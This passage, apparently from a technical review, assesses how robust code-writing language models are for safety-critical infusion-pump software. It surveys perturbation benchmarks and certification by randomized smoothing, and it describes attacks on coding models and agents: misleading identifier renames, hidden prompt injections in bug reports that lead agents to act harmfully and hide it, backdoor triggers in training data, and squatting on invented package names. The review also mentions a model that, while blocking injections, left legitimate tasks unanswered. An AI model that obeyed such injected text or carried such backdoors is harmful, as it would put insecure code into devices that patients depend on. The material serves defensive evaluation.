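| Fine-tuned on unedited data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on edited data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on edited data raised the score on edited requests by 0.5 percentage points and lowered the score on original requests by 1.0 point. The fall in relative degradation from 12.8% to 8.2% therefore overstates the improvement, because relative degradation also falls when a model does worse on the original requests. By a rough calculation from the average scores, the lower original score accounts for more than half of the fall. A certificate based on relative degradation alone would count this worse performance on original requests as greater robustness.

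The averages also combine very different results from individual models. Training on edited rather than unedited data cut CodeLlama-7B's relative degradation from 28.3% to 11.2%, but raised it from 12.2% to 15.2% for DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model in the study. The best datasets had edits in 50% to 70% of the requests. Doubling the amount of data helped four of the six base models, and tripling it generally gave little further improvement.

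Training on character edits produced some of the largest gains in robustness, but training on sentence edits produced no statistically significant gain. This is disappointing for safety-critical work because a spell-checker can remove most typos before they reach the model, while engineers will always phrase their requests differently.

Paul and colleagues tested four older models (Falcon 7B, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's Codex and Meta's Llama 2) on 600 textbook and 300 real-world Java tasks. Software replaced words in each task with others that appear in similar contexts, sorted the results by distance from the original, and tried them in order until the model failed. On average, the models failed after two to three words were replaced. By one distance measure, Gemini Pro had a minimal distance to failure of 0.53 and a maximal safe distance of 0.50. Codex scored slightly lower, and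 the other two models failed at about 0.40.

All four models were less robust on harder tasks. Paul and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of independent paths through a reference solution, and grouped the tasks by that number, from one to six. The correlation between the number of paths and the minimal distance to failure was about −0.98 for every model, although it was weaker with some other distance measures. It is probably this strong because it compares six group averages, and individual tasks would vary much more. The models were also less robust on multithreading (several parts of a program running at once), text-matching patterns and data structures than on simple arrays and strings. This is a bad sign for pump software, which has to record timed doses while handling alarms and button presses.

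Some of these failures may be unrelated to wording. The search called a model about 14 or 15 times per task. A model with a 7% chance of a random fault on each call would fail after about 14 calls on average, even if the request never changed. Repeating the original request would separate random faults from failures caused by wording.

The definition of failure also matters. Paul and colleagues at one point say a model fails when its program behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original request. By that definition, a model that wrote the clock-hour program for every wording would be perfectly robust. Elsewhere they describe comparing the model's program with a reference program, which would catch the error.

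### Reasoning, feedback and newer models

A model that works through a problem before writing code might be less easily misled by wording. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* by telling models to outline a solution in pseudocode first. They applied seven kinds of edit to 210 hard Python problems and 298 longer, more realistic tasks. They compared robustness on two models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

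Reasoning through an outline made the pass rate more stable under some edits and less stable under others. Translating the request into another language and back changed the pass rate, up or down, by an average of 10.3% without the outline and 6.4% with it. Altering word endings changed it by an average of 10.1% without the outline and 22.1% with it. An outline gives the model more chances to produce a different plan. In one scheduling task, odd capitalization alone switched Qwen from a priority queue to a step-by-step simulation.

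These models were prompted to reason, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason. Liu, Song and colleagues tested one such model, GPT-5 mini, but only on unedited requests, where asking for an outline lowered its pass@1 on the hard problems from 55.2% to 49.0%.

Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, studied a task closer to safety-critical practice. Their system translates C code into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. They used 50 C files, 30 of them unpublished automotive code, and made 51 kinds of edit that should leave the code's behaviour unchanged. After each translation, the system compiled the Rust program and compared its behaviour with the C program's on many automatically generated inputs. It sent any errors back to the model for another try.

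On unedited code, GPT-4o mini's pass@5 was 69% without feedback and 79% with up to four rounds of feedback. Most edits made little difference. The main exception was moving blocks of code into new functions, which may have made the program's structure harder to follow.

Weiss and colleagues then drew 10,000 random sets of 20 translation runs, each with different edits. Average success within these sets was almost the same as with unedited code, but the worst and best results for each file differed widely. Taking the best result raised pass@5 by up to 9% over unedited code. Variation can therefore help a system that has a reliable oracle to choose among the versions, but the worst case matters more for a system without one.

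The system also did 12% better on public files than on the unpublished ones. The unpublished files had more branches, and the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Either difference could make public benchmarks a poor guide to a manufacturer's own code.

None of these experiments tested how a model released in 2026 responds to rewording. Weiss and colleagues ran two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, but only on unedited code. Current models probably cope much better with typos and synonyms, so it would be misleading to apply the 78.2% figure for small base models to them. But the problem may remain, because robustness fell as tasks got harder and engineers now give models much harder tasks. A certifier would need to repeat these tests on the model it is certifying, with tasks hard enough to reveal differences. Liu, Song and colleagues had already decided not to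 use HumanEval and MBPP because they considered them too simple.

### When two requests ask for the same program

All these measures assume that the edited request is equivalent to the original, meaning that exactly the same programs satisfy both. It can be hard to determine whether two requests are equivalent.

Suppose an edit to a request changes "the total must be at most 10 mg" to "the total must be less than 10 mg". If a patient who has received 5 mg asks for another 5 mg, the original wording allows the dose and the new wording forbids it. In code, the difference is one character (<= or <), and only a test with a total of exactly 10 mg will detect it. If an evaluator wrongly assumes the edit preserves the meaning, a model that follows the new wording will fail that test and a model that overlooks the change will pass.

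A model could also score perfectly on robustness by ignoring the details of every request, so a good test needs to include some edits that should change the program, such as changing "at most" to "less than" or 60 minutes to 90. The model should write a program that behaves differently after these edits and an equivalent program after edits that preserve the request's meaning.

Even a small edit can change what a request means. Swapping two letters turns "10 mg" into "10 gm", which a reader could take to mean ten grams, a thousand times the intended limit. Replacing words with synonyms automatically can also change the meaning. One of ReCode's examples replaces "string", meaning a piece of text, with "chain". The rewordings that Paul and colleagues accepted include "replace a specified protagonist while another character", where "protagonist" stands for "character" in the sense of a letter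 or symbol. They deliberately kept awkward wordings because people make mistakes too, but a human programmer might also fail on that one.

This may partly explain why Liu, Foundjem and colleagues found in 2025 that word edits did more harm than sentence edits. A synonym chosen without regard to context can change what the request means, whereas translating into another language and back usually produces a sensible sentence.

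Translation can still make a request ambiguous. One HumanEval task asks whether a list "contains any two numbers" closer together than a threshold. In an edited version that Liu and colleagues print, the program must check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could easily mean that every pair must be close. A worked example beneath the request rules out that reading, because the answer is "true" for a list that contains both 1.0 and 5.0, with a threshold of 0.3.

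Wang and colleagues had five annotators compare ReCode's edited prompts with the originals. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged that the meaning was exactly the same. The other 10% matter because a worst-case score uses several edits per task. If each edit had an independent 10% chance of changing the meaning, about 41% of tasks with five edits would include at least one that did. Even a perfect model could then get a poor Robust Pass score. The real effect is probably smaller, since some slight changes in meaning would not affect the tests.

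A reworded request can be vaguer than the original, so some programs satisfy only the new wording. Any program that limits the total dose over the past 60 minutes also satisfies a request to cap the dose "in an hour", but a program that limits the total within each clock hour satisfies only the vaguer request. An evaluator who rewords the precise request into the vague one and keeps the old tests will penalise a model for a reasonable interpretation. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues give "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries" as requests with ostensibly the same intent, but only the first specifies SQL, so a query in another database language could satisfy the second.

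For safety-critical software, evaluators could start from an approved requirement and have engineers who know the product review every rewording. They would also need to test boundary cases. Even the careful pump request doesn't specify whether a dose given exactly 60 minutes ago still counts.

### When the model should ask a question

If an engineer asks for a cap on the dose "in an hour", the best response may be to ask whether that means any 60 minutes or each clock hour. Pass@k counts that question as a failure because there is no program to run, but gives full credit to a program that correctly guesses the intended meaning.

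A fairer evaluation would score ambiguous requests separately. The model would gain credit for asking about the ambiguity and lose credit for guessing without telling the engineer. It would also lose credit for asking questions about clear requests, since otherwise a model could do well by always asking.

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask which meaning was intended. It could stop, or choose an interpretation and record it for review. For the dose cap, the natural choice is to apply the limit to any 60-minute period, because this also keeps every clock hour within 10 mg. But a stricter program is not always safer, since a pump that withholds a drug the patient urgently needs can also cause harm.

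Rewording a request can help engineers find ambiguities before anyone relies on the code. They could ask a model for the function in several ways, then run all the programs on the same dose histories. If some programs allow a second 10 mg at 14:05 and others refuse it, the engineers know what to clarify. This method misses an ambiguity if all the programs follow the same reading, so it cannot replace a careful review of the request. A worked example in the request would remove this ambiguity: "After 10 mg at 13:55, the pump must refuse any further dose at 14:05."

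## Robustness to deliberate manipulation

In adversarial manipulation, someone deliberately changes a model's input to get faulty or insecure code. Unlike an engineer who mistypes the dose-cap request, an attacker might want the pump to let a patient receive double the limit.

For accidental differences in wording, a manufacturer needs the expected failure rate, which weights each version of a request by how often engineers use it:

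expected failure rate = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the share of requests with wording x, and f(x) is the probability that the model writes a faulty program for that wording. An attacker ignores P(x) and looks for the wording that fails most often:

worst-case failure rate = the largest f(x) among all x in S

S is the set of versions that the attacker can give the model. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of a huge number of equally common rewordings and never fails on the rest. Its expected failure rate is 1% and its worst-case failure rate is 100%. An attacker who tries 300 rewordings at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that makes the model fail.

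### Describing the attacker

A worst case means nothing until the evaluator specifies what the attacker can do. This specification is called a threat model, and it has four parts:

- Access: which inputs the attacker can change, and whether the change persists or affects only one request.
- Knowledge: what the attacker can see of the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its scores for possible outputs, and attackers who see only its final output. Anyone can have the weights of an open-weight model.
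- Budget: how many attempts, how much computing power and how much money the attacker has.
- Goal: any faulty program, one particular weakness, or a harmful command on the developer's computer.

Researchers disagree about how large a budget to assume for an attacker. In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues assume that usage limits and costs rule out millions of queries. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

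An attacker can reach a code-generating model through at least five channels.

| Channel | Who could use it | Example in the pump project |
|---|---|---|
| The request | An insider, or an intruder on the server that passes requests to the model | Someone alters a sentence before the model receives it |
| Names and comments in existing code | Anyone whose code ends up in the project | A shared file contains a misleading variable name |
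| Documents and repositories that an agent reads | Anyone who can post a bug report or a web page | A bug report contains a hidden instruction |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes code that a model provider might collect | Sample code online contains a rare trigger |
| Invented package names | Anyone with an email address | A test script installs a malicious package |

### The request

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of training or prompting models to write secure code (SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the comments and descriptions that accompany a task. Under these attacks, only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional. Automatic code scanners had overstated the methods' security by a factor of 7 to 21, partly because 37% to 60% of the programs they rated secure did not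 work.

The three methods mostly rely on models that are now old. Some of the attacks also change what the request asks for. One changes "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", and a model that leaves out the validation is following the altered request. This is dangerous in practice, but it isn't a failure of robustness to meaning-preserving changes.

Liu and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers filter suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Such a filter can catch odd spelling but can't distinguish an attacker's fluent sentence from an honest engineer's. For the pump, a better defence is to take each request from an approved requirement and check that nobody has altered it on the way to the model. This does not protect against an insider who can change the requirement.

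Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, tested much larger rewrites. They took 100 puzzles in the style of the programming site LeetCode and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each in seven ways. Five of the rewrites aimed to preserve the task, and two reversed its goal, one mildly and one completely. Nine models then attempted the 700 rewritten puzzles. These are three models' pass@1 scores, in percent, on the originals and on the first five kinds of rewrite:

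| Model | Original | Told as a story | Told as a game | Moved to another subject | Altered examples | Irrelevant constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.0 | 63.4 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 44.7 | 37.8 | 22.0 | 54.3 | 37.6 |

In one original puzzle, the task was to count the passengers over 60, with each age stored at a fixed position in a text record, and Claude solved it. When the same puzzle was retold as a game, Claude's program started reading each age one character too late.

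The exact figures are unreliable. Claude's overall score on the stories is 63.4%, but its scores by difficulty are 48.5% on easy puzzles, 34.0% on medium and 47.1% on hard, and no average of those three can reach 63.4%. Some rewrites also changed the task. Roh and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic, on a scale of 1 to 10. Stories scored 8.89, but irrelevant constraints scored 3.82. A model falsely told that every input is a palindrome, for example, could reasonably write a program that fails the original tests. When the rewrite reversed the goal, the tests often still checked for the original answers, so a model could pass by ignoring the change.

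The study shows that rewriting a request can substantially raise or lower a score, and that models differ greatly. It can't show how far an attacker could lower the score, because it tested only one rewrite of each kind per puzzle and didn't search for worse ones.

### Names and comments in existing code

Coding assistants automatically add nearby code to the model's input, usually without identifying who wrote it. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) exploited this by renaming variables and functions, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. In a demonstration on GitHub Copilot, renaming one variable led the assistant to write a database search that an outsider could hijack. GitHub has since fixed that case.

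*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of renaming identifiers on AI-generated code depends on the new names. The researchers used public Python files with missing sections, and kept only those that an agent had completed ten times without producing the target weakness. They then renamed identifiers in three ways and had six coding agents, all running the same Qwen model, fill the gaps. Names chosen to suggest an insecure design produced the weakness in 31.1% of attempts on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. The comparison favoured the chosen names, because the attackers had up to ten rounds of changes and kept the first version that worked in a trial.

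Telling the agent to avoid security weaknesses barely helped. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, the average attack success rate fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but the rate rose in 15 of them. Seven code analysers found none of the target weaknesses in the renamed files, as expected, because the files did not contain any.

Scanning the agent's finished code is more promising. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if one of two free scanners, Bandit or Semgrep, flagged the new code, so a developer who ran both would have been warned of every successful attack. But an attacker who knows this can look for weaknesses that the scanners miss. The attacks in *XOXO* often made the model leave out a check, and scanners have trouble detecting missing checks.

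### Documents and repositories

An agent may read bug reports, web pages and other people's code while it works. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this material and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. In the coding scenarios, 2.51% of attempts succeeded. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually would not have.

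Other tests give very different rates. Injections succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs in *INFUSE* (2026). In *LivePI* (2026), malicious repository links worked in all four attempts on four of five models, but this is a tiny sample. These rates depend on how skilled the attacks are and how the agent is set up, as well as on the model, so a certificate that gave only a success rate would be hard to interpret.

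Attacks that people have actually planted seem weaker. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 hidden instructions from GitHub against five models. Four models never obeyed, while a small, fast one obeyed about one time in five. That is still a concern because developers tend to choose small models for agents that process every new bug report. Blocking an attack can also leave the legitimate task undone, as happened in the 22 of 43 runs where Claude Opus returned no answer.

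Deleting hidden comments before the agent reads a page stopped all 43 attacks, but it also deletes legitimate hidden instructions, and an attacker could switch to visible text. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. For the pump, the agent could work offline and use only approved documents. Neither measure protects against a misleading variable name in approved code, because the name contains no instruction to block.

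### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before the model exists. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists ways to do this: publishing repositories, contributing to popular projects, posting on developer forums, and inflating a repository's popularity so that more people copy it. The attacker aims to give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

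According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), a poisoned program can survive a provider's checks only if it compiles, behaves like the original and contains a trigger that is rare in ordinary code. A trigger this rare can also escape robustness tests, because an evaluator could try thousands of typos and synonyms without producing it.

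A larger training set may not make a model harder to poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) cites a 2025 study titled "Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples". One defence, the spectral signature, searches for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a model. It requires the training data, which a pump manufacturer that buys access to a commercial model does not have.

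A simpler attack is to poison a library of examples that the model consults while it works. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), 79 of 85 such attacks succeeded against Code Llama 13B, an older model, and 78 still succeeded when the requests were reworded. A manufacturer can defend against this by controlling who may add to the library, but someone must then review every addition.

### Invented package names

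Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names and wait for a developer to install the package, without manipulating the model's input. A pump's own software may use no external packages, but the scripts that build and test it might.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, about the same share as for the commercial models of 2024. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several providers. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

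Few people seem to be exploiting this so far. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because the attacker registers a package under the name the model recommends. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 package recommendations from models that run on a developer's own computer, and about half of the names were already registered, many as lookalikes of well-known packages. A manufacturer can let agents install only from an approved list, though how well this protects depends on how well new entries are vetted.

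### Random edits and searches

Liu and colleagues edit tasks with typos, synonyms and rephrasings, and call these edits adversarial. The attacker they describe can query the model and see its code, and in their 2025 paper this attacker uses each output to refine the next attempt. Their 2026 experiment instead applies nine preset kinds of edit to the test tasks and never uses a model's answer to choose the next edit.

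A test based on preset edits can prove that a model is vulnerable, since an attacker could make any of the edits that cause a failure. It can also estimate how well the model handles ordinary mistakes. But a good score does not show that the model would withstand an attack, because the worst edit may not be among those tested. The measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

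In *XOXO*, Štorek and colleagues took the HumanEval+ tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved and kept trying new variable names until its program failed a test. This broke 92% of the correct answers, after an average of 145 queries. On models where they could compare the two methods, a search that used the model's confidence to combine promising changes raised success on ordinary bugs by at most 8.79 percentage points, so most of the damage came from repeated attempts. Some of it may have been chance, since Claude's output can vary even at a temperature of zero.

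Attacks with a specific goal take more work. Getting Claude to write code that worked but contained a security weakness took an average of 4,690 queries and succeeded on 40% of tasks. That is still far fewer than the millions of queries that Liu and colleagues rule out.

An evaluator could turn the preset edits into a simple adversarial test by making up to 1,000 attempts per task and reporting the share of tasks broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. ReCode's worst-case score, which uses five versions of each request, is roughly equivalent to giving an attacker five attempts. Someone must then check the successful edits, because a search for failures will also find edits that accidentally changed the task. This check is easier when the edits only rename variables, because software can largely confirm that the code still does the same thing.

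Even this would not cover attackers who have the model's weights. Paul and colleagues found perhaps only one study, from 2023, that used a model's internal calculations to search for requests that break code generation.

### Attackers who adapt

Evaluators often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, further training of an attacking model, and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

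Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95%of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so stressing the user's request did not help.

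A fixed set of attacks is even less informative if the attacks were developed against weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition on other models. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A certifier that tested Opus only with the Qwen attacks would have given it a perfect score.

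Providers can also train a model on a published set of attack examples, but this may teach it to resist those examples without making it robust to new ones. When Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of their own attack, new attacks of the same kind still succeeded more than 87% of the time.

Red-team testing, in which people try to break the system as an attacker would, lets the attack change in response to the defence. Its results are meaningful only when reported with the effort put into the attack. About 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. For safety-critical software, the number of scenarios broken matters more than the success rate, because an attacker needs to find a working attack only once and can then reuse it. A reused attack may not work every time, so testers should also repeat each successful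 attack to measure how often it works.

Successful attacks in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. A certifier should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and keep it the same for every model. Otherwise, a model could look safer simply because it was attacked less. The certifier should also repeat the test as new techniques appear and let testers invent their own.

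The red team should attack the manufacturer's whole process, including its tests and reviews. For nearly half of the HumanEval+ tasks, the attacks in *XOXO* led at least one model to write a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests. For the pump, a realistic assignment would be to get the manufacturer to release a program that allows a double dose. If the team fails, the result shows only what that team could not do with its budget, and a better-funded attacker might still succeed. Ruling out every attack in a defined set would take a mathematical proof.

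## What a mathematical or statistical guarantee can cover

People use "certified" for three claims about a model, only one of which is that a proof rules out every successful attack in a defined set.

| Claim | Example for the dose cap | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing found no failure | The model wrote a correct program for all 200 rewordings that the evaluator tried | The next rewording fails |
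| The failure rate is below a bound, with stated confidence | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests lead to a faulty program | The pump gets one of the rare faulty programs |
| No failure exists within a defined set of changes | The program behaves the same whichever single variable someone renames in the existing code | Someone renames two variables |

A red-team test that finds nothing supports only the claim in the top row. A manufacturer that treats this result as a proof will probably check the code too little.

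### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that no small change to an input can alter the answer of a classifier, a model that picks from a fixed list of labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the version described here for images, because other proof methods could not handle networks large enough to label ordinary photographs.

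Suppose the pump has a camera and a classifier that labels the loaded cartridge "morphine" or "saline". The method has four steps:

1. Vary the input. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Take a majority vote. Run the classifier on every copy and return the most common label. This voting system is a new, "smoothed" classifier.
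3. Bound the winner's probability. Count how often the winning label appears in a fresh batch of copies, and compute a lower bound p on its true probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.
4. Convert the bound into a radius. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, the largest size of input change up to which a proof guarantees that the answer stays the same. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.

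To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the original image. An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the cloud by some distance d. The evaluator knows only that at least a share p of the original cloud gets the label "morphine". In the worst case for the evaluator, all the points labelled "saline" lie on the side towards which the attacker moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. After the move, the share labelled "morphine" is

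Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

If d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), this stays above one half and "morphine" still wins the vote. No other arrangement of the labels is worse, so the guarantee holds for any classifier.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. On this scale, a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Larger radii need many more copies. With 100,000 copies, the radius is only about 1.9 even if every copy gets the same label.

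On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, taking 110 seconds per image. The proof covers the voting system, so it no longer applies if the manufacturer runs the original classifier once to save time. It also holds only with 99.9% confidence, because p is estimated from a sample. The proof guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

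The formula also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) describes classifiers that pass the standard procedure even though a tiny change to the image changes their output. It also gives a fix that adds almost no overhead for images. A certificate should therefore cover the software that computes it as well as the model.

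### ENBECOME and a radius of 1.63

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to models that classify code. Its method, ENBECOME, protects against attackers who rename identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions. One of the paper's tasks is defect detection, in which a model decides whether a piece of code contains a defect.

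ENBECOME makes 100 variants of the code. In each one, it picks about 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes some of their characters, so that "env" might become "enQv". The model classifies every variant, and ENBECOME returns the majority answer. Distance is now the number of identifiers an attacker has renamed.

The certificate depends on how often an attacker's names survive this scrambling. If the code has h identifiers, k of them stay unscrambled and the attacker renames r, then the chance that at least one of the attacker's names stays unscrambled is

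β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

ENBECOME certifies the answer against r renamings if

lower bound on the winner's probability − β · upper bound on it > 0.5

For a snippet with seven identifiers, one of which stays unscrambled, β is r/7, where r is the number of renamings. If all 100 variants get the right answer, the lower bound is about 0.933 and the upper bound is about 1. Subtracting β for three renamings from the lower bound leaves 0.933 − 0.429 = 0.504, which is just enough to certify robustness. Four renamings leave 0.362, so even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to four.

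Han and colleagues tested the method against three published attacks on CodeBERT, a small model for analysing code. The average attack success rate in defect detection fell from 42.43% to 9.74%. They report a 0.29% drop in accuracy in their abstract, but their results table shows a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%. On CodeLlama, a larger model, attack success fell from 68.74% to 28.65%. Its accuracy fell from 48.16% to 45.75%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, so a stable answer from it would be of little use.

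The average certified radius for CodeBERT was 1.63, and the average snippet had 6.55 identifiers. Each snippet's radius is a whole number of renamed identifiers, and very different sets of radii can have the same average. Among 100 snippets, the average would be 1.63 if 37 had a radius of 1 and 63 had a radius of 2, and every snippet would then be safe against one renaming. The average would also be 1.63 if 53 had a radius of 3, one had a radius of 4 and the other 46 had a radius of 0, which means no protection. A certifier would need the share of snippets with a correct answer at each whole-number radius, which is how Cohen and colleagues report their results for images.

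One statement of the guarantee covers up to r renamings, but another covers fewer than r. This small inconsistency matters because r is a whole number, so for a snippet with a radius of 1, the second version covers no renamings.

The proof has two gaps. It treats scrambled identifiers as blanked out, so that the attacker's name and the original name leave identical variants. But ENBECOME changes only characters, and traces of the attacker's name can remain. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as though they were independent, which is wrong for a model that relies heavily on one of the renamed identifiers. Subtracting β alone would close the second gap but shrink the radius for some snippets. The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on the proof, though an attacker who designed renamings to survive the vote might succeed more often.

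### From labelling code to writing it

A model that writes code has far more possible answers than the two available to a model that labels it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token texts. If each text counts as a separate answer, 100 requests for the dose cap might produce 100 different programs with one vote each. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that smoothing is essentially useless in this form.

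Many of those 100 programs may do the same thing. One might store past doses in a list and another in a queue, yet both block the same doses. A fair vote would count such programs together, but no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how far apart two wordings of a request are. If the evaluator counts changed words, replacing "60 minutes" with "90 minutes" is a smaller change than rewording the whole request, but only the new time limit should change the program. A certificate for "any one changed word" would therefore reward a model for ignoring the time limit. Renaming identifiers in existing code avoids this problem because it preserves behaviour, and *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) used the number of renamed identifiers as a distance.

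Research on certifying language models has mostly covered short answers. *CluCERT* (2025) describes the use of smoothing for text as limited and existing methods as computationally expensive. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates of robustness to random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, but leaves long-form generation to future work.

### Possible repairs

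One repair is to group programs by what they do. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, generated 100 programs for each task, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude 3 Haiku. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every test input written by GPT-4o. The system returned a program from the largest group if that group was big enough, and otherwise returned nothing. On programming-contest problems, it returned a program for 36.8% of tasks, with a 2% error rate. With a stricter threshold, it returned a program for 15.6% of tasks, with no errors.

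Two programs can land in one group by accident. If a share δ of possible inputs reveals the difference between them, m random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m

Suppose 1% of random dose histories expose the error in the clock-hour program. Then a test of 100 histories will miss the error 37% of the time, and a test of 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that some test inputs include doses on both sides of an hour boundary, but a model that failed to account for that case may not generate any such inputs.

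The method also relies on incorrect programs failing in different ways. Programs with random errors usually do, so they form small groups, but a misread request can produce a large group of programs that are all wrong in the same way. On the HumanEval tasks, Ravuri and Amarasinghe found four high-confidence answers that were wrong, all because of misread requests. Adding one clarifying sentence to each request fixed them.

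Using the model's own confidence would avoid the need for extra programs, but in tests on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was far too weak a signal to decide which pump functions need no check. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) scored 17 measures of uncertainty by how often a failing program received a higher uncertainty score than a passing one, where 50% is chance. The best measure for each model and benchmark reached only 60% to 70%. Larger models may do better.

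Another fix is to certify only whether a program passes or fails, as judged by an oracle, so that there are again two labels. Seferis and colleagues apply this idea to images, using a second model to sort responses into harmful and harmless. Smoothing then guarantees that the majority label stays the same. This guarantee is too weak for a pump, which runs only one program, because it would still hold if 49% of the programs were faulty.

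Their correction for a mistaken oracle doesn't suit code either. It assumes that the oracle errs at the same rate on correct and faulty programs, in which case the observed pass rate remains a safe lower bound on the true one. Tests of code mostly err by passing faulty programs. If 90% of programs pass and the tests accept 40% of faulty ones, only about 83% of the programs are correct.

An evaluator can test every change in a small enough set, without smoothing. Suppose a manufacturer allows requests only in a template with three slots and ten approved phrases for each. The evaluator can then run all 1,000 possible requests. If the configuration always gives the same output for the same input, and a reliable oracle accepts all 1,000 programs, then none of those requests causes a failure. If an engineer later adds an eleventh phrase to a slot, the guarantee does not cover requests that use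 it.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

For larger sets, an evaluator can still bound the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

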